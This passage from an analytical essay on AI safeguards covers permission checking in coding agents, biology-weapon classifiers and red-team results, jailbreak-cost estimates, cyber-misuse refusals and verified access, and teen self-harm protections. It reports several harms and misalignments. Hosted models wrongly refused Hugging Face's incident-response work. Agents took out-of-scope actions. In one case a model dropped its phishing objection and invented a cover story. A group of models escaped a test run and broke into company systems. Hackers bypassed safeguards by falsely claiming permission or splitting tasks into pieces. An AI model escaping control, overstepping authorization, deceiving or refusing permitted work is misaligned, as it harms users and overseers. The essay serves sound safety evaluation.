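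A newer version of Claude Code did somewhat better on the same requests. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) reports that it missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 authorized ones. It therefore blocked 46% of out-of-scope actions and 37% of authorized ones, and with so few cases that difference isn't enough to show that it could tell them apart. The equivalent checks in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 93% and 80% of out-of-scope actions, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic.

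Yang and colleagues partly defend the checkers, explaining that a checker can't reliably enforce a rule it has never seen. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one example, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the user never says so.

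Still, a checker can treat a vague request as a reason to block, and Anthropic says auto mode should do this. Its stated principle is that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, Anthropic writes in its design post that if a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches", auto mode would block the deletion of shared branches because the request was vague. On these tests, the classifier often failed to meet that standard.

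When the researchers added the missing rule to each request, in one sentence stating which targets the agent could change, Claude Code's misses on the same 24 actions fell from 16 to 2, and its wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. (The earlier count was 13 misses and a third run gave 10, because the classifier doesn't always give the same answer.) When the three agents redid the tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

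The researchers took those sentences from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. Real users would have to know their own limits and remember to write them down. That may be a lot to ask for every request, but a company could state many of those limits once, in a standing policy.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

In its design post, Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action. Both that post and the August announcement recommend human review for high-stakes systems. The advice is sensible, but the planted-command study suggests it will work only if people see few enough prompts to stay attentive.

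Others prefer containment. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that it allowed 11% of planted commands. He wants agents to have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in an isolated environment (a sandbox), restricting their network connections, and keeping passwords and keys out of their reach. An agent can't leak a key it can't read, whether it is overeager, mistaken, deceived or misaligned. Containment also covers attacks that fit none of Anthropic's four categories, because it doesn't require anyone to recognize them.

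Sandboxes have practical drawbacks. Anthropic describes them as safe but hard to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring and much useful work requires network access. Zhong and colleagues found that poorly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of their 290 reports. Some blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, which pushed users to turn the sandboxes off. Others left valuable files inside the sandbox, where the agent could still damage them. But a sandbox can also reduce approval fatigue. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that its own sandbox cut permission prompts by 84%.

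Making changes reversible is another option. Zhong and colleagues built a file system called YoloFS that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes. Since nobody can undo a leak, YoloFS also asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

But if a developer and a colleague run jobs on the same cluster through the same account, a sandbox that lets the agent cancel the developer's jobs will also let it cancel the colleague's. In cases like this, something still has to check whether the user authorized the action.

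### Whether checks follow authorization

Jing, Chen and colleagues tested this ability directly in *Same Operation, Different Permission* in October 2026. Each of their 50 scenarios contains four versions of one operation, such as a refund. The agent has valid permission in two versions and lacks it in the other two, for example because someone has withdrawn it. A check that always allows or always blocks therefore gets exactly half of the versions right.

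The researchers ran eight guardrail setups, not including auto mode, on 160 of these cases. Two setups got all 160 right, so current models can follow permissions when given the evidence. At the other extreme, Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content, allowed every permitted operation but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. An unauthorized refund, for example, contains nothing offensive for such a filter to detect.

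The two top performers scored very differently on a harder set of 1,215 requests taken from examples for existing access-control software. Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model, was right 99.1% of the time and wrongly approved one request. OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard was right 84.2% of the time, and most of its errors were refusals of permitted requests, of which there were 174. Requiring both models to approve each request eliminated the one wrong approval but also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen had allowed.

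Some of the apparent protection came from malfunctions. In one setup, the researchers asked a smaller model to give its decision together with its findings and supporting evidence. None of the 80 forbidden operations went through, but the setup correctly denied only 22 of them. It blocked the other 58 because it couldn't read the model's answer, and it blocks any operation when that happens. For the same reason, it let through only 10 of the 80 permitted operations. After the researchers forced the answers into a fixed format, the setup still blocked every forbidden operation and let through 71 of the permitted ones.

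Yang and colleagues found the same problem with Claude Code. When they replaced its usual checking model with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1. But the new model refused to answer all 197 requests that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorized actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134. Counting only the misses would have made the stronger model look much better at the job.

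## Classifiers against help with biological weapons

The classifiers that AI companies use against help with biological weapons have a much narrower job than auto mode, which has to judge almost anything a coding agent might do. Anthropic has also described the danger in unusual detail, so the stated threat can be compared with the tests.

### Who the classifiers should stop

Anthropic turned these safeguards on in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The threat model in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) starts with individuals or groups who have a basic background in science or engineering. The main concern is that a model could give them sustained guidance, answering dozens of questions over weeks or months. Experts had told Anthropic that making biological weapons takes skill and often fails, so a beginner would need repeated advice.

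Anthropic provisionally left out threats where a short conversation is enough, such as someone getting a good plan in one sitting and carrying it out alone. It acknowledges that it isn't confident about how likely such threats are. It also offers less assurance about approaches to biological weapons that it didn't study, and it counts as harm only what a model adds to the tools attackers had in 2023.

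Anthropic considers seven ways an actor might get sustained help. It worries most about a publicly known jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. The others are finding a jailbreak independently, buying one, abusing an exemption for approved customers, stealing the model, using a copy that somebody else stole, and asking questions that look harmless. The protections against theft in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cover only non-state attackers. Anthropic keeps its list of specific weapon threats secret to avoid encouraging anyone, which is a good reason, but outsiders can't check whether the list omits an important threat.

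By 2026 Anthropic was worried about more capable people. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes sophisticated actors who know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research and may work for states with weapons programs. Anthropic also judges that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors.

A separate threshold covers novel weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a web summary of Anthropic's documentation for an earlier model, describes the relevant actors as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, who might cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic has since changed the threshold from models that can "significantly help" such actors to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic says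 its models may already provide significant help but don't substitute for that expertise, so a model can be quite useful to such a team without crossing the threshold.

According to Anthropic, OpenAI adopted a broadly similar safety framework within a few months of Anthropic's. OpenAI's biology filter first runs a fast check for whether a conversation is about biology, and only conversations that are go on to a second check that uses more compute (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*).

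### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic builds its classifier from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules sort uses of the model into three groups: forbidden, possibly acceptable but relevant to the threat, and clearly acceptable. A language model writes example questions and answers for each group, and Anthropic trains the classifier on them. To change what the classifier blocks, the company rewrites the rules, generates new examples and retrains it.

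In the first version, one classifier read the user's message and another read the reply as the model wrote it. Attackers found ways to make each text look harmless on its own. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the reply together with the question. This caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run, so they split the work into two stages.

The first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal values that the model computes anyway while it writes. It costs almost nothing, so it can screen every conversation. When its score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, a separate classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two scores:

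$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they stop more attacks than either does alone.

Training the probe poses a problem, because it has to judge a reply word by word, while the training examples are labeled only as a whole. Most of a harmful conversation may be harmless. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave each position $t$ a weight in training that depends on this average, $\bar{z}_t$:

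$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t / \tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'} / \tau)}$$

With a small $\tau$, nearly all the weight falls where the probe's estimated probability of harm is highest. The probe can then rate a harmless opening as harmless without penalty, but is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm.

### Why testers look for universal jailbreaks

A universal jailbreak is a single jailbreak that works for most forbidden requests in a domain. Anthropic tested mainly for universal jailbreaks because its threat model involves someone who needs dozens of answers. A jailbreak that works only once would help that person little, since they would have to start again with each new question. The jailbreak must also leave the model's answers accurate and detailed enough to use.

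This test matches its threat better than the tests for most of the filters in earlier sections, but it has the same gap as the threat model. A jailbreak that works on only two or three questions wouldn't count as universal, yet it could do serious harm if one short conversation can give an attacker most of what they need.

### Red-team results

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, added 23.7% to computing costs, and raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. These results are now mostly of historical interest.

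In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of Anthropic's classifiers on the first of eight questions. Four answered all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Anthropic used this result to support its biology safeguards, but the questions were about chemical weapons. The classifiers it deployed were also smaller than the version tested and tuned to refuse less often. Anthropic points out most of these differences.

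It also tested nearly final classifiers on biology, and they blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 jailbreak attempts. All the attempts came from combining 25 questions with known methods, so this was another fixed list. On two public sets of biology questions, the classifiers blocked only 65% and 72%. Those figures are less worrying than they look because both sets omit the most dangerous questions by design.

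Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions. In the last column, a jailbreak is serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| Version | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Real requests refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on question and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
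| One classifier for both | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The newest version adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. During a month of real traffic, it refused 1 in 2,000 requests (0.05%). Anthropic calls this an 87% drop, which is correct relative to the original rate of 0.38%. Relative to the first row of the table, the drop is only about a third, and the two middle versions refused even fewer requests. The best probe alone let through about 1.4% of some 7,000 recorded attacks.

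The evidence that the newest version is harder to break is thin. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on it and found one serious jailbreak. If jailbreaks turn up independently at an average of $\lambda$ per test, the chance of finding at most one is

$$P(X \le 1) = e^{-\lambda}(1 + \lambda)$$

At the previous version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 48% chance of one or none. Even at the oldest version's rate, that chance would be about 12%. The savings in computing are clear, but the gain in robustness over the previous version could easily be luck.

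No red-teamer found a universal jailbreak for the newest version. Participants in the bounty program hadn't found one for the previous version either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Whether a universal jailbreak is found therefore depends partly on who looks for it.

### Four companies, the same attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* compares four companies, whose models it tested in the summer of 2026 with 1,500 fixed jailbreak attacks. The attacks combined components from a set of 67, mostly collected from public sources. An experienced red-teamer chose 500 of the combinations, and the other 1,000 were random. An attack had to work on half of 8 questions in a domain, then on half of another 24. Attacks that passed both rounds faced all 72 questions, and those that worked on at least 75% counted as universal jailbreaks.

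The table gives FAR.AI's estimate of what an attacker with its tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | $102 | >$14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | $307 | >$14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |
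| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 | >$14,200 |

The entries above $14,200 are cases where random search found nothing in 1,000 tries. FAR.AI didn't treat this as proof that nothing exists. By the rule of thumb for zero successes, the true success rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, in which case an attacker would need about 333 tries on average. FAR.AI estimates that this search would cost $14,200.

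This figure is a lower limit on what attackers would spend on average, although FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend. At a success rate of 3 in 1,000, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding within the first 100 tries. The figure also applies only to someone drawing at random from the same pool of fixed attacks, and FAR.AI left out methods that adapt to the target. Because the figure is the same in every such case, it can't be used to compare Claude's resistance to biology attacks with Grok's.

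Biology is the only domain where random search failed on all four models, probably because all four companies filter it heavily. When the researchers sent the same questions without any jailbreak, the companies' systems blocked between 81% and 100% of the biology questions before the model wrote anything. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked none of the explosives questions this way. But random search can also fail without heavy filtering, as it did on the chemical questions for GPT-5.6 Sol, which blocked almost none of them at this stage.

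The result for biology is also less certain than the others. FAR.AI used automated judges to decide whether an attack had worked. In a check against human labels, the judges missed 33% of successful biology attacks, compared with 11% for hacking. If they missed a third of the answers from a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology questions, it would score 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The judges did identify ten universal biology jailbreaks among the expert-made attacks on the older Grok 4.3 (and none on Grok 4.5), but they may well have missed others.

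### Eleven months without a filter

None of these tests covers traffic that never reaches a classifier. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging.

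Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, and Anthropic says many of the vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable actors in its threat model. In the formula for how much harm a safeguard removes, $s$ was zero on this route, however good $c$ was elsewhere.

Anthropic later had a model search the conversations for harmful biology. Most of the 1,197 conversations it flagged as high risk came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised the real risk, but it now considers other gaps of this kind more likely. Its first risk report, in February 2026, didn't cover the feedback platforms.

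### Does blocking text remove the help that matters?

A classifier can withhold advice, but it doesn't affect an actor's materials, equipment or practical skill. How much it helps depends on whether advice is what most would-be attackers lack, and experts disagree about that. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing such weapons. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the risk was uncertain and that there were no solid real-world statistics to quantify it. The company introduced the classifiers as a precaution, before it had established that Claude Opus 4 needed them.

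Anthropic has also argued that even a successful jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% under one and 32% under the other. This loss would be a useful second line of defense, but FAR.AI cites newer research in which it disappears as models become more capable.

A patient actor could avoid jailbreaks by asking for the answer in harmless-looking pieces. In 2025 Anthropic considered this unlikely to work because it had designed the classifiers to block it. The red-team exercises provide little evidence that the design succeeds, because participants worked from a set of openly dangerous questions. The classifiers read one conversation at a time, so they can't connect innocent questions that someone spreads over several weeks and accounts.

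Anthropic took a blunter approach with Claude Fable 5. At launch, it sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules, which cut these diversions by about 85%, mostly by letting Fable 5 answer everyday health and study questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model because they are "dual-use", meaning the same knowledge serves both medicine and weapons.

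Blocking whole subjects should work better against someone who splits a harmful request into smaller questions, because many of those questions fall within the blocked subjects. But it also means Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research. The protection also depends on the weaker model being less useful to an attacker. Anthropic published the 85% figure, but not how often harmful requests get past the revised classifier.

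### Raising the cost, watching and banning

Developers' main reply to such doubts is that a jailbreak now takes far more time and skill than it used to, which should stop many of the beginners in the 2025 threat model. This is much less reassuring about the states and expert teams that Anthropic has since added, because they can easily spare $14,200 or 50 hours of skilled work.

Anthropic also tries to find jailbreaks quickly and fix them. It pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, monitors forums and black markets, and runs slower but stronger classifiers over past conversations. In one test, it trained a classifier on variations of older attacks and cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took less than an hour, but deploying it could take days.

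On this basis, Anthropic expected an effective public jailbreak to be available no more than one day in every five to ten. Over two months, that could still mean 6 to 12 days. The gaps between those days would hinder someone who needs steady advice as problems come up, but not someone who saves up their questions until a jailbreak is available.

The third reply is that companies can see misuse and ban the people responsible. According to KEYT, Anthropic says providers can see real-world use that even governments cannot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*, five of the cases involved dual-use biological research, and Anthropic responded by banning accounts and strengthening its safeguards.

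The people in these cases were researchers, whereas the 2025 threat model was about beginners. The five cases can't show who the typical attacker is, because Anthropic picked them for being notable and a beginner who gave up after a refusal would never appear in such a report. But they do suggest that Anthropic was right to widen its list of actors. None of the biology cases involved Fable 5, but that model was available for only part of the period.

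### Open-weight models

A banned user can move to another company's model, or to an open-weight model on their own computer, where the developer can't filter requests, read logs or close accounts. For its study, FAR.AI got detailed answers to harmful questions from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model it had jailbroken. It used these answers to judge whether other models' answers contained the same information. Outside experts reviewed many of the questions, but FAR.AI didn't assess whether the answers were accurate, so this is evidence that the model will answer but only weak evidence that its answers would help.

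Anthropic justifies the classifiers by arguing that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If that's true, blocking Fable 5's answers denies them those capabilities until an open-weight model catches up. But Anthropic's 2025 definition of harm compares its models only with the tools available in 2023. By that measure, the classifiers would still appear to prevent just as much harm after a free model began offering the same help.

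## Refusals and access checks against criminal hacking

A company that doesn't want its model to help criminals break into computers can't just block the subject, because people who protect computers ask for the same things. Penetration testers, whom clients pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, need to find flaws and write code that exploits them, just as extortionists do. Anthropic writes that the difference lies in context, meaning who is doing the work and under what authorization. A safeguard that processes only text has no way to confirm the user's identity or authorization, so it has to rely on guesswork.

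In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), GPT-5.5 refused to write a working demonstration of a published software flaw for a user with an ordinary account, but wrote one for a user OpenAI had vetted. GPT-5.5 also refused the vetted user's request to try the demonstration on a live server, while GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model, did so.

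### Current safeguards

Developers train models to refuse clearly malicious requests, run classifiers that block suspicious ones, monitor accounts and ban abusers, and reduce refusals for security professionals who prove their identity.

Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 sort requests into four groups. Anthropic aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing and developing exploits. It also blocks a large share of "low-risk dual use", such as scanning public systems, as a safety margin. Only the fourth group, benign work such as fixing known flaws, should normally get through. So for ordinary accounts, Anthropic mostly doesn't try to distinguish penetration testers from criminals with these classifiers, and aims to block both.

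Verified access programs are supposed to restore the tester's access. The table gives the terms of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company revised in October 2026, and of OpenAI's program, Daybreak.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | Identity or business check, multi-factor login |
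| Anthropic, Red Team | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations, up to 75 users | Also background checks, company-controlled devices and proof of real testing work |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Authorized attacks on systems such as power grids | Organizations, up to 25 users | Also an in-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Defensive work | Organizations and individuals | Identity check and a hardware security key for individuals |
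| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorized penetration testing, exploit development | Organizations | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Approved members still face limits. Anthropic bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with stated malicious intent, and usually requires members to let it retain their data. OpenAI restricts members to testing systems they own or have explicit permission to test. On its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red members get fewer refusals.

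The tiers also differ a lot in what they allow. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them on an ordinary account and 2.0% with Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only through Red, completed 95.0%. Blue removes the filters around the model, so nearly all of the refusals in this test must come from the model's own training. The test consists of offensive tasks, so it provides little evidence of how much Blue helps with defensive work.

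### Prompt logs from hackers' machines

Coding assistants keep a record of users' prompts on their computers. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, published a study of such records. Hackers had exposed them online by mistake, as Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The records came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

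Talos concluded that the safeguards "did not provide much protection". Most of the time, users just claimed to have permission, saying, for example, that they owned the server or were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty (a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws). Some split the work into pieces that looked harmless, and others saved a claim of authorization in the assistant's memory to avoid repeating it. Talos found none of the elaborate jailbreaks that researchers use to test filters.

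One operator wanted to email tens of millions of addresses under a misleading subject line. The model at first called the plan "phishing-adjacent", but dropped its objection after the operator said the addresses belonged to former users of his own site. It also made up an innocent explanation for why the files carried the names of other companies.

Other models did resist some requests. Several prompted the user for a link to a bug bounty program or a written agreement before testing a company's systems. Another resisted helping a man build a tool to knock websites offline, but only after it had written the basic version. One hacker who met refusals switched to an uncensored model, which did the work without objection. A model's help didn't guarantee success, since one operator's log contains about 1.9 million password guesses and no successful login.

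That operator may have been a legitimate tester. Some of the logs pointed to real consulting work, while others contained attacks on a server that the operator knew didn't belong to the target. Talos had 64 of the operator's sessions and still couldn't tell whether the work was legitimate, so a classifier that reads one request at a time has little chance of doing so. In a clearer case, a researcher gave the model a bug bounty's list of permitted targets, and it helped produce more than 40 findings. Refusing all such work would have stopped this researcher too.

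These results are consistent with FAR.AI's random search, which found no universal jailbreak for hacking on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI used questions that were obviously harmful, whereas many of the requests in the logs would have been fine if the user had been telling the truth.

### Who is missing from the logs

Talos describes cases and doesn't report a refusal rate, and its sample probably makes safeguards look worse than they are. Suppose a model refuses to help 900 of 1,000 would-be criminals, who give up within the hour, while the other 100 run hacking operations for months. Nearly all of the logs later found on exposed servers would come from those 100, so a safeguard that stopped 90% of people would look almost useless.

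People who leave their logs exposed may be worse than average at getting around safeguards, so the sample could instead understate how often criminals succeed. Talos also mostly leaves out which model handled which request, so it's unclear how many of these hackers faced the newest classifiers. The study is good evidence that simply claiming to have permission can work on several products, but not of how often it works.

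Developers have a different sample, the people they caught. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, and 80% had misused Claude Code. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, although better detection may explain part of the increase.

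Guru and colleagues chose these accounts because they had enough detail about what each user did, so the sample underrepresents people who left after an early refusal. It also omits anyone Anthropic never noticed. A ban can limit further harm, but many users in the sample had already received help.

In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic describes hacking by suspected state-sponsored groups and criminals who used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. It found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, its more capable models. The stricter safeguards on those models may be the reason, but the hackers may also have found the other models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse.

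Neither Talos nor Anthropic says how many of the people in Talos's logs had already lost their accounts. Without that number, it is hard to tell whether monitoring catches most of the hackers who get past refusals or misses nearly all of them.

### A refusal during a break-in

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, discovered that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The agent had stolen credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Staff wanted to use AI models to go through a log of more than 17,000 events and work out what the agent had done.

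Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) confirms that commercial hosted models blocked work on the company's investigation of an attack, because the requests contained real attack commands and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later named the models that had "refused a large part of that work" as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

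Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 list log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart as benign, so these refusals were mistakes by its own standard. The attacker faced no comparable obstacle. It turned out to be a group of OpenAI models that had escaped from a test run with deliberately relaxed safeguards.

It's hard to say how much damage the refusals did. Cisco Talos writes in a newsletter that they delayed the response, but Hugging Face doesn't estimate the time lost in its disclosure. The company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, which also keeps stolen credentials from leaving their systems. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have run into high refusal rates, but gives no figure.

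A safeguard that reacts to alarming text can block a defender who shares the logs of a real attack, which are full of such text, and help a criminal whose request to "test my own server" contains almost none. The mismatch concerns the actor, because the stated threat is a person without permission but the safeguard reacts to wording.

Verified access could have helped Hugging Face, since Anthropic's Defense tier covers incident response. But Anthropic aims to decide on those applications in two days, so a company that discovers a break-in on Saturday and then applies may wait until Monday, and would need to enroll beforehand to avoid the delay. Both developers also warn that approved members will still meet some refusals.

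### Verified access and stolen accounts

A claim of permission is useful evidence only if criminals are less likely to make it than defenders. For any signal $s$, such as a typed claim or a verified account, Bayes' rule gives the odds that the user is a criminal ($C$) instead of a defender ($D$):

$$\frac{P(C \mid s)}{P(D \mid s)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(D)} \times \frac{P(s \mid C)}{P(s \mid D)}$$

Suppose there is one criminal for every 99 defenders. Both can type "I own this server" equally easily, so that claim leaves the odds that a user is a criminal at 1 to 99. If half of the defenders but only 5% of the criminals get verified accounts, the odds among verified users fall to 1 to 990. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why verification programs must make verified accounts much harder for criminals to get than for defenders.

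Some criminals could pass the checks under their own names. Anthropic's September report describes a hacker who claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Individual bug bounty hunters can apply for the Defense tier, and an identity check would confirm only who they are. The tier doesn't cover exploit development, which limits what a criminal would gain from it.

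Other hackers could steal an account. Talos found that some hackers appeared to be using compromised business accounts, and Anthropic describes criminals who stole an API key (a code that lets software use a model) from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Neither says the accounts were verified, but the method would work on a verified account with the same weaknesses.

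Both companies have tightened their rules against this. Anthropic requires Defense members to replace API keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key would work for about three and a half days on average. That is much shorter than three weeks, but one of the break-ins in Anthropic's report went from first access to bulk theft in hours. The Defense tier will stop accepting long-lived keys on December 15, 2026.

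OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual members since October 1. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that these make it much harder to take over an account by phishing or with a stolen password. They are less effective against malware on a member's computer, because it can copy the browser cookies that keep the member logged in. For its most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from approved network addresses, so a thief would have to work from inside the member's network.

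The checks can also fail. OpenAI removed some individual members from Blue after finding a fault in its verification process. Anthropic relies partly on applicants' own statements about their security, much as payment-card certification relies on a questionnaire. OpenAI says in its application form that it doesn't expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

Even so, verified access seems to be an improvement. A criminal who could once get help by typing a sentence now has to commit fraud or steal an account, and the company can close a stolen account once somebody notices. Verified access moves part of the problem to stolen accounts, but probably makes the overall problem smaller.

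This holds only if claiming "it's my own server" no longer works on ordinary accounts. Otherwise, criminals have no reason to steal a verified one. GPT-5.6 Sol's 1.5% completion rate suggests that OpenAI's ordinary accounts are strict about openly offensive hacking requests, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the test included false claims of permission or tasks split into pieces. Verification also doesn't affect anyone who uses an uncensored model.

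OpenAI wrote in May that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. An identity check covers the first. The bug bounty researcher in Talos's study had recorded the other two in the model's instructions as a list of permitted targets. If network rules enforced such a list, someone who stole the researcher's account could use it only against those targets, whatever they told the model.

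## Self-harm safeguards in chatbots used by young people

A teenager who tells a chatbot about feeling hopeless usually isn't trying to get past its safeguards, but the chatbot can still cause harm through its replies or by failing to notice that the teenager needs help. Many safeguards respond to clear statements of danger, so they can miss danger that is only hinted at over many messages.

### What each safeguard does and when

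OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) describes most of the common measures, some of which the company was still planning at the time. Another common measure is age prediction, in which a company estimates whether a user is a minor instead of trusting the birthday they entered.

| Measure | Harm it should reduce | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting crisis language | The chatbot gives harmful information or encouragement | When a message or draft reply looks dangerous |
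| Hotline message | A person in crisis doesn't reach human help | After the user expresses suicidal intent |
| Age prediction | A minor gets the weaker protections meant for adults | Whenever the system estimates the user's age |
| Parental controls | Parents can't see or influence how their child uses the chatbot | Once a parent sets them up |
| Alert to a parent or trusted contact | Nobody close to the user knows about the crisis | After the system detects acute distress |

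The hotline message in ChatGPT, for example, refers people to 988 in the United States and to Samaritans in the UK.

The hotline message and the alert both depend on the detector, so all three do nothing if a teenager never writes anything that the system recognizes as a crisis. Age prediction and parental controls can take effect earlier, but neither makes the chatbot better at detecting indirect signs of a crisis.

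### What OpenAI admitted and changed

In a post published on August 26, 2025, the day the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but eventually give an answer that breaks its rules "after many messages over a long period of time". OpenAI also wrote that its classifier had let through some replies because it rated them as less serious than they were.

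*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) reports that Anthropic, like OpenAI, has publicly described the difficulty of keeping a model safe throughout a conversation. Every company the paper discusses at least has filters that react to suicide-related words or phrases in a single message or reply.

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published a week after the August post, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and said it planned to send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. According to OpenAI figures later reported by The Decoder, an updated model raised compliance with the company's rules on suicide-related conversations from 77% to 91%. OpenAI said the model was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations.

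OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a more direct response to gradual risk. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to use earlier warning signs when it interprets a later request. A separate model writes "safety summaries", short notes about serious concerns that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. These summaries matter because someone might mention suicidal thoughts on Monday and ask an ordinary-looking question in a new chat on Tuesday.

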